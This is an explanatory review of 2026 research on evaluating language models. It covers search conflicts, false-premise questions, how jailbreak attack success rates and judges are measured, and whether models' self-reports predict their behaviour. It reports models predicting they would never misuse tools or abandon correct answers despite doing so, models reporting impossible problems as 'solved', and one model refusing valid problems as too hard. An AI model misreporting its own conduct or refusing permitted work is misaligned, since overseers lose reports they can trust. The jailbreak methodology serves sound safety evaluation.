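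Feeding the detected conflicts back to the model worked better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with search results and 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. Simply telling the model to weigh the evidence carefully raised the score to 86.8%, nearly half of that gain. The full gain for three other models was between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

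When the method detected a conflict in an initially correct answer, revision made the answer wrong 1.6 to 3.9% of the time. For example, one model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer to match several search results that wrongly described chewing it as illegal. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it can show that sources disagree but not which to believe.

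### Questions with impossible premises

Sometimes the question contradicts the facts. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage that doesn't mention how many settlements the Normans controlled. When asked for the number, a model replies that the passage doesn't give it, but when asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it multiplies and answers 4,800. Four small models flagged unsupported facts 8 to 30 points less often when the question made those facts usable in this way.

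This is not clearly a mistake, because "given that" can introduce a supposition, and someone who asks a hypothetical question wants the arithmetic done. Madiraju accepts this reading, because the main experiment included no instruction to reject facts introduced in the question. The right response depends on whether the user is posing a hypothetical or is mistaken.

Some small models accept a question's premise even when it is plainly false. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device. The model answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions with invented content, and it wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

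A model's confidence is little help in spotting questions that rest on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which had this flaw. Using a model's confidence to pick the flawed question from a pair containing one of each kind was right 49 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strongest recent test uses engineering problems, where a calculation can show that the premise is impossible. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a flawed one that differs in a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and the loads make the left end lift by 3.49 mm. Both versions include a gauge reading for that end, which matches the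 lift in the valid version but puts the end 2.84 mm below its original position in the flawed one.

Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and they were not told in the prompt that a problem might be flawed. A model passed the flawed version of a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld an answer. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3.

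The valid versions again help show whether a model rejected the flawed problems because it found the flaws. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems without finding the flaw in any of them. It also rejected 14 valid problems, and its only complaint in every case was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". On the beam problem, Fable 5.1 pointed out that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest, set it aside and calculated the lift.

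Whether that reply is a failure depends on who uses it. An engineer who read it might be happy with it, but a program that read only the status would pass on a solution to an impossible problem. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose and not in the structured part of the answer that a program would read.

The available statuses also affected the result. Yang and Wang reran four models with "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked the models to name and explain any defect. The table compares the two formats on 30 pairs per model, or 16 for Sonnet 5.

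| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With the new format, every model rejected nearly all the flawed problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. Asking for an explanation may have prompted the models to check the premise, as well as giving them a better way to report a flaw in it. The size of Opus 5's gain is also uncertain, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the original format. The last column is the fairest summary, since a model can't raise it by rejecting or accepting everything. By that measure, the new format helped three models considerably, while Sonnet 5.5 got one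 fewer pair right.

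## What does an attack success rate measure?

People use attack success rates to predict which models will best resist future attacks, so Chouldechova and colleagues treat the rate as an estimate of an unknown probability.

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker achieves a goal under a given threat model. The threat model can be divided into three parts: a criterion for success, a population of goals from which the attacker's goal is drawn, and the conditions the attacker works under, including the number of attempts allowed. A test uses a list of goals in place of the population and a judge's verdicts in place of the criterion, and either can be a poor substitute.

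Most research on attack success rates concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a request its developer forbids. The rate is calculated the same way for prompt injection.

### When is it fair to compare two rates?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the estimands are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

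They show how a published comparison of two jailbreak methods fails the first condition. The comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one on the same model. Both rates were the share of goals achieved, but the researchers collected one response per goal for the older method and 392 for the new one, counting a goal as achieved if the most promising of the 392 succeeded. An attacker with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the new method could have scored higher even if its individual attempts were less likely to succeed.

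Extra attempts can account for most of a method's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful questions to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88% success rate on the same model with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge.

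The second condition can fail because some goals on the list aren't harmful. One of the 160 questions asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. The earlier study's reported success rate of above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

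### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose the goals are sound and the attacker gets one attempt at each. The judge can still miss a real success or flag a failed attack. Its true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it flags. Every flagged response is either a real success or a failed attack, so on average:

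reported rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems. The error rates in this table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
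| Reported rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B appears 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge flags its responses more readily. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

The choice of judge can also change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak method a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

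A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from responses whose correct labels are known. For System A, it gives the correct value, (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50. But if the tester measured the judge's error rates only on System A and used them for System B as well, the result for B would be 0.73, and the false gap between the systems would widen from 14 points to 23.

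Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a failure of this kind in judges that mark exam answers. On biology questions, sharing one correction between two models produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The correction also amplifies errors when a judge is poor, because it divides by the difference between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. For one judge, that difference was only 0.09 on one of the models, which multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before sharing a correction, but this requires much of the labelling that sharing would avoid.

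### How repeated attempts change the rate

If an attacker has a chance p of success on each try, the chance of failing once is 1 − p. The chance of failing k independent tries in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 2% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Both figures are correct success rates for the same model, so readers need to know the number of tries to interpret either one.

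The judge's false positives accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model is perfectly robust and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. Over 100 tries, the judge will flag at least one response about 63% of the time. If the same judge catches every real success, it will flag at least one response from the model with the 2% weakness about 95% of the time. The true rates of the two models differ by 87 percentage points, but the reported rates differ by only 32.

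False flags matter most when real successes are rare. If an attack really succeeds on 0.1% of tries, about ten in eleven of this judge's flags will be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics, where an automatic checker's approval was more likely to be wrong when a model had taken more attempts to get it.

Even without judge errors, a small sample gives a biased answer if the tester simply inserts the measured success rate into the formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses an unbiased estimate based on c successes in n tries:

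estimated chance of success in k tries = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. If one of ten tries succeeds, half of the possible groups of five include that success, so the estimate for five tries is 50%. Inserting 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%.

### When tries are not independent

If a model gives the same response every time, repeating an attack does not raise the chance of success. An adaptive attacker learns from earlier tries, so later ones may be more likely to succeed, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. If a provider blocks an account after a few suspicious requests, the figure will be too high.

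A judge may also make the same error repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues report that two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Suppose a judge's 1% false-positive rate comes entirely from one goal in 100, on which it is wrong every time. A perfectly robust model will then have a reported rate of 1% after 100 tries at each goal, instead of the 63% expected if the errors were independent.

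Differences between goals cause another problem, even if the tries at each goal are independent. Two models can have the same average success rate of 2% per try but very different rates over 100 tries. If every goal has a 2% chance per try on the first model, its rate over 100 tries is 87%. If attacks on the second model always succeed for 2% of the goals and never for the rest, its rate stays at 2%. Putting an average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, which equals the actual rate only if every goal is equally easy to achieve.

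Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the chance of success varies between goals and use this to predict the rate at a larger number of tries. Their main prediction, for going from n tries to N, is:

share of goals unachieved after N tries = share unachieved after n tries × (n / N)^a

The exponent a is small when many goals have almost no chance of success. If 40% of goals remain unachieved after 100 tries and a is 0.4, about 16% should remain after 1,000. This method used 100 tries per goal to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that one jailbreak method had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one at 15 tries.

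### How reliable are the judges?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses to harmful requests. One judge was a classifier trained specifically to label responses as harmful or harmless. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short set of instructions. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the true-positive rate. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the attack success rate that each judge's labels imply. The people's labels imply a rate of about 45%.

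| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The chat models were usually right when they flagged a response, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the models' instructions, so better wording might have helped. The results are weak evidence of how well frontier models would do.

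Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but it can't help with Qwen2.5-7B, which mainly errs by missing harmful responses. Precision also changes with the true rate. On a model with a true rate of 5%, the classifier's error rates would produce a reported rate of about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to 17%. The correction based on true- and false-positive rates avoids this problem as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

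*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. On the 520 responses from Llama 3, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, compared with 5.0% according to a human annotator. The cutoff also mattered for one judge, which rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6% across both models, while counting only ratings of 5 gave 1.3%.

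Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. A model asked to write fake news might produce an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will count this as a successful attack, while a person may decide that it couldn't harm anybody. Other disagreements were mistakes, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. A single person produced their human labels, so they don't treat those labels as ground truth.

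The judge's instructions also affect the measured rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its judging instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 2.1 points. Much of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions were best.

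An attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the requests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on every pairing of requests and judges from five safety benchmarks. Changing the judge usually moved a model's rate more than changing the requests did, although the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. One benchmark's judge flagged 97% of the responses to that benchmark's requests, while the other four judges flagged about 12% to 45% of the same responses.

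### Asking for more than one positive result

The most pessimistic study of judges, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, March 2026), collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. It then tested four judges on a subset in which half the responses were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which was right 90% of the time in Gao's study, had an accuracy as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack.

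The choice of responses probably explains much of this difference. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that another judge had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted their budget. Their result therefore shows that judges are poor at sorting suspicious responses, not that they are wrong about half of all responses. But suspicious responses determine the success rate when a test counts an attack as successful if any of many tries is flagged. In one comparison, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for precision.

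Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flags are correct and the flags are independent, the chance that at least one flagged response is a real success rises from 50% with one flag to 94% with four.

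A tester could count an attack as successful only if at least three of 100 tries are flagged. With the 1% false-positive rate from the earlier example, this rule would cut the reported rate for a perfectly robust model from 63% to 8%. It would also cut the rate for the model with a real 2% weakness from 95% to 58%, so it reduces false alarms but misses more real weaknesses. The rule doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, so someone should still read a sample of the flagged responses.

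When an attack targets an agent's actions, a program can sometimes replace the judge by checking what the agent did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) compared three frontier models, used as judges, with a program that graded the severity of an agent's actions. Each model gave the same grade as the program in more than 85% of cases. But all three missed every case in which a later step made an earlier harmful action worse, which again shows that agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right.

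### When a comparison holds up

The same formula that exposes judge error also supports a defence of the measure. If the judge has the same error rates on two systems, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

reported difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

An imperfect judge can still support a comparison between two systems if both face the same threat model and number of attempts, and someone has checked that the judge's error rates are the same for both. As long as the judge flags real successes more often than failed attacks, the reported rates will then rank the systems correctly on average, although the gap between them will look too small.

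Large differences also tend to remain when the judge changes. All eight judges used by Wan and colleagues found the same one of two jailbreak methods more effective, by 58 to 91 points. Two of them disagreed about which of the two Llama models was more vulnerable, but the human labels showed hardly any difference between those models. With each of Zhang's twelve sets of instructions, DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of six models and MiniMax M2 as the safest, while the models in between changed places. Among Khan and Hadfield-Menell's 13 models, Gemma 2 was always one of the three safest, but the position of one model fine-tuned for finance varied by nine places.

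Random judge errors have little effect on model rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated these errors 1,000 times by flipping labels, and the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 to 0.98 on average. The simulation can't rule out the more serious problem of a judge that consistently favours one model.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that meets many of these conditions. It tested leading models in July using the same pool of 1,500 fixed attacks. It counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. The 1,000 attacks chosen at random included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The order was the same for the 500 attacks chosen by an expert, which included 385 universal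 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two models.

Timm and colleagues also checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which is some evidence that it treats different companies' models alike. But of the four models in the headline comparison, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the labelled sample. The labelled responses for the other companies came from earlier models.

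The missed successes also make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the judge misses 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that truly works 95% of the time will score about 73% and won't count as universal. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't prove that none of the 1,500 attacks truly passed the threshold, and they don't measure robustness to adaptive attacks. Comparisons between subject areas are even weaker. The judge missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model could appear safer in biology simply because the judge missed more of the successful attacks there.

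## Do self-reports predict how a model behaves?

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested models' predictions of how often they would give way under pressure, using controls that most earlier studies lacked. They found that the predictions mostly described how AI assistants behave in general, with a bias in the model's own favour.

### How the experiment works

The experiment uses nine behavioural evaluations. Seven measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user disputes it, picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points, shows demographic bias in loan or job decisions, answers exam questions correctly, lies under pressure, misuses tools under pressure, or takes harmful actions such as blackmail. The other two measure how often a customer-service agent at a simulated airline breaks the airline's rules or hands a difficult customer to a human.

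Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. For each entry and evaluation, they did the following:

1. They divided the evaluation into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one exam subject.
2. They measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each condition. For sycophancy, the model answered 20 questions per subject, and a user then insisted that a different option was correct. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.
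3. They asked the model to predict each rate. The simplest question describes the situation and asks in how many of 100 such cases the model would change its answer.
4. They asked the same question about capable AI agents in general.
5. They correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across conditions. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

The matched question about AI agents is the most important control because it shows how well a model can predict its own behaviour without self-knowledge.

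A low correlation could also mean that the measured rates are too noisy to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach:

noise ceiling = √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between two simulated repeats of the same measurement. If the repeats correlate at 0.81, a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.90 with the measurement. The study dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, nine because the model never showed the behaviour and six because the rates were too noisy.

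### What the predictions contained

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Information in the question | About the model itself | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The predictions were much better when the models were given the exact items, but they still reached less than a third of the noise ceiling. The small difference between the two questions about the same items could easily be chance. The items evidently gave the models useful information, but it was equally useful for predicting how AI agents in general behave.

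Two further comparisons support this reading. When models saw the exact items, their predictions about themselves correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27). When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its own measured rates in other conditions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same records to predict the other models' behaviour and did better, at +0.28.

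The best predictor involved no questions at all. The average of the other models' measured rates correlated with a model's behaviour at +0.53. This isn't a cheap alternative to asking, since somebody has to run the other models on the same conditions, but it shows how much of the behaviour is common to all of them. Blandfort and Pawar turn it into an estimate of how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular:

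model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is 56%. The estimated shares ranged from about 4% for exam knowledge to 97% for breaking the airline's rules. Models find the same exam subjects hard, so failing to show self-knowledge about them means little. The airline result is more informative. A model that knew its own tendencies could have reported much about them, yet self-predictions made with the test items correlated at only +0.11. But these items included only the start of a long conversation, so the models may have failed because the rest was hard to predict.

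The experiment doesn't rule out self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' behaviour, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with the remaining variation in behaviour, and +0.21 for sycophancy. Some of this could be self-knowledge, or the models may have noticed something in the items that the average of the others didn't capture. Models also seemed to predict their own tool misuse better than other models' misuse in the conditions used to develop the methods, but this advantage disappeared in the final test.

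Frontier models' simple self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so frontier models' self-reports may be modestly more accurate.

### A prediction of zero in every subject

Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own sycophancy poorly. Asked how often it would abandon a correct answer, it predicted 0% in every subject. It did abandon correct answers, and more often in some subjects than in others, so a developer couldn't use these predictions to decide which subjects need extra checks. When the model saw the exact items, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average behaviour of the other models was a better predictor, at +0.37.

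A model that predicts it will abandon none of its correct answers could still have a low average error. If it abandons 5% of them in some subject, its prediction of 0% is only five points off. A developer who checked the average error might then conclude that the model predicts its own behavior well, although it predicts 0% for every subject.

In the example subject that Blandfort and Pawar print, Llama also predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant in general. So the model can make this denial even when it isn't asked about itself.

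### A bias in the model's favour

On average, though, models answered differently when asked about themselves. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When the models could see the exact test items, the difference was nine points. For exam knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

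Simple self-reports underestimated measured behaviour by an average of 19 points across the nine evaluations. The largest gap, 42 points, was for misuse of tools under pressure, which every model predicted it would never do.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general instead, because the answers are less biased. The average error for this question was closer to zero, at −7 points, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For picking wrong answers to earn points, for example, self-reports were only two points too low on average, while the general question gave rates 31 points too high. Changing the question removes much of the bias toward flattering answers, but the predicted rates are no closer to the measured ones. Ignoring direction, the typical error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the self-report.

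### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their own bias towards "yes". The models differ in how much more often they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Blandfort and Pawar showed each model example questions and trained it to state how often it had answered "yes" to questions of that kind. They then tested it on kinds of question that weren't in the training. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and its behaviour.

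| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Training improved every model's predictions, but it also changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, so a tester has to measure the behaviour again after training. Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, but according to the published figures, Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better.

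The improvement did not carry over reliably to other evaluations. After the training, the correlation between self-reported and actual sycophancy rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, which teaches a model to predict features of its next response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, so a model can evidently learn to predict a single response without learning how it tends to behave.

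### A questionnaire written for language models

The Big Five may have failed to predict anything in Kocielnik and colleagues' study only because human personality traits are the wrong thing to ask about. Contreras (June 2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 questions about known habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits.

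To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 ordinary prompts five times, which produced 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five traits. The table's last column is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is roughly the highest correlation a perfect self-report could reach.

| Trait | Correlation of self-reports with people's ratings | Reliability of the ratings | Highest possible correlation |
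|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings of them was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.56 or more, so the low average is evidence that the self-reports were poor and not merely a result of noisy ratings. The clearest case is guardedness, which covers caution and refusals. People saw stable differences between models in guardedness, but the models' self-reports did not match those differences. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

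Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 was most of the maximum the ratings allowed, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (correlation 0.12), which can be counted without raters.

Each model also gave nearly the same answers every time. Such consistency shows that a questionnaire measures something stable, but that may only be how the model talks.

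Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and he did not correct for testing several traits. Still, a developer who checked self-reports only against a model judge could find agreement that would not appear in a check against human ratings.

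*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' questionnaire scores with their choices in 3,200 scenarios, using mostly older open models. The two differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, but this figure is hard to interpret because a questionnaire rating and the share of times a model picks an option are different quantities. The models' behaviour also varied by 23.4 points on average between settings such as giving advice and carrying out a task, so a single self-description could not have been right for all of them.

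### Confidence during long tasks

A developer running an agent for hours would like early warning if it is going to fail. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the agent's stated confidence gives that warning. Five open-weight models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At every step, each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

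Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts went on to succeed. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, still much too high.

Confidence can be too high throughout and still be useful if it is lower for failures than for successes. Li and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.50. The AUROC of stated confidence was only about 0.60 halfway through, but 0.85 at the last step.

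The main reason seems to be that agents change direction. On one set of questions, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87% of attempts, and averaged 8.5 switches per attempt. In one example, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador was 70% confident in a search that it soon abandoned. That rating may have been accurate for that search, but it had little to do with the final answer. After the last switch, confidence became steadily more closely related to success.

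The pattern was weaker in programming tasks, where early actions change files and are harder to abandon. Confidence halfway through these tasks had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence signal checked on one kind of task will work on another.

Companies could publish such checks when they release a model, but they seldom do. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed reports on major model releases since GPT-4. The GPT-4 report included calibration curves, which plot stated or estimated confidence against accuracy, but none of the later reports surveyed gave a calibration measure. The survey covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and several other companies, but it stops at GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't show what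 companies published with newer models.

### Why a claim of stability is weak evidence

A model that has read 300 pages of leases may say that their length has not affected its judgement. But it produces that statement in the same context as its answers, so whatever distorted the answers may have distorted the statement too. In experiments, irrelevant text raised Qwen3-32B's stated confidence even when its reasoning was identical, and a small study found that Claude's confidence drifted during a conversation. These experiments did not question a model during a successful attack, so we can only infer that a model misled by a hostile document would also give false reassurance about it.

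A developer can avoid this problem by asking the model in a fresh context, but the model then has to predict its response to text it hasn't read. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why this is difficult. While a model processes a prompt, its activations may contain information about the response it is about to give, but it does not compute how often it would respond that way across many situations. Stability likewise concerns many possible contexts. This explanation fits the results of their training experiments, but they present it as a hypothesis and did not test it directly.

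A model that claims to be stable may also be repeating what training taught it about how assistants talk. The evidence for this is indirect. In the demographic bias evaluation, smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with each other but at only 0.35 with the models' own behaviour. Both Blandfort and Pawar and Contreras think that training produces a shared self-description, but neither study tested this by varying the training.

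A model may have information about its likely accuracy but not use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of three small open models for one direction that tracked how often a model answered a question correctly and another that tracked the confidence it stated. Both quantities could be read from the activations, but the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. A method can find different directions for two quantities that tend to rise together, so this doesn't prove that the quantities are unrelated. With another method, the cosine was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

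Self-reports depend on wording, which is the best-supported reason to be cautious about them. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate fixed answers to 99 trivia questions, using prompts that differed in wording but not meaning. Changing the prompt moved 4 to 9% of the ratings across an 80% threshold. Wording may not explain all the changes for Claude Sonnet 5, since it ran with its default level of randomness.

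Wording that makes a behaviour sound worse can have a much larger effect. When Blandfort and Pawar explained that the behaviour they were measuring was choosing a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to zero. The explanation made the model's answer useless, even though it gave the model more information about the test. Rewriting the question about tool misuse in slang led one model to report some misuse, and its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.47, but the same wording did not work for the other models.

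### Where self-reports can help

These results count most strongly against broad forecasts of behaviour, and narrower reports can be much better predictors. When Meyer and colleagues had models state their confidence along with each short answer, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5. Asking each question three more times and counting matching answers gave lower AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, because the models often repeated their mistakes. The exact figures are unreliable, however, because DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Claude Sonnet 5 only eight.

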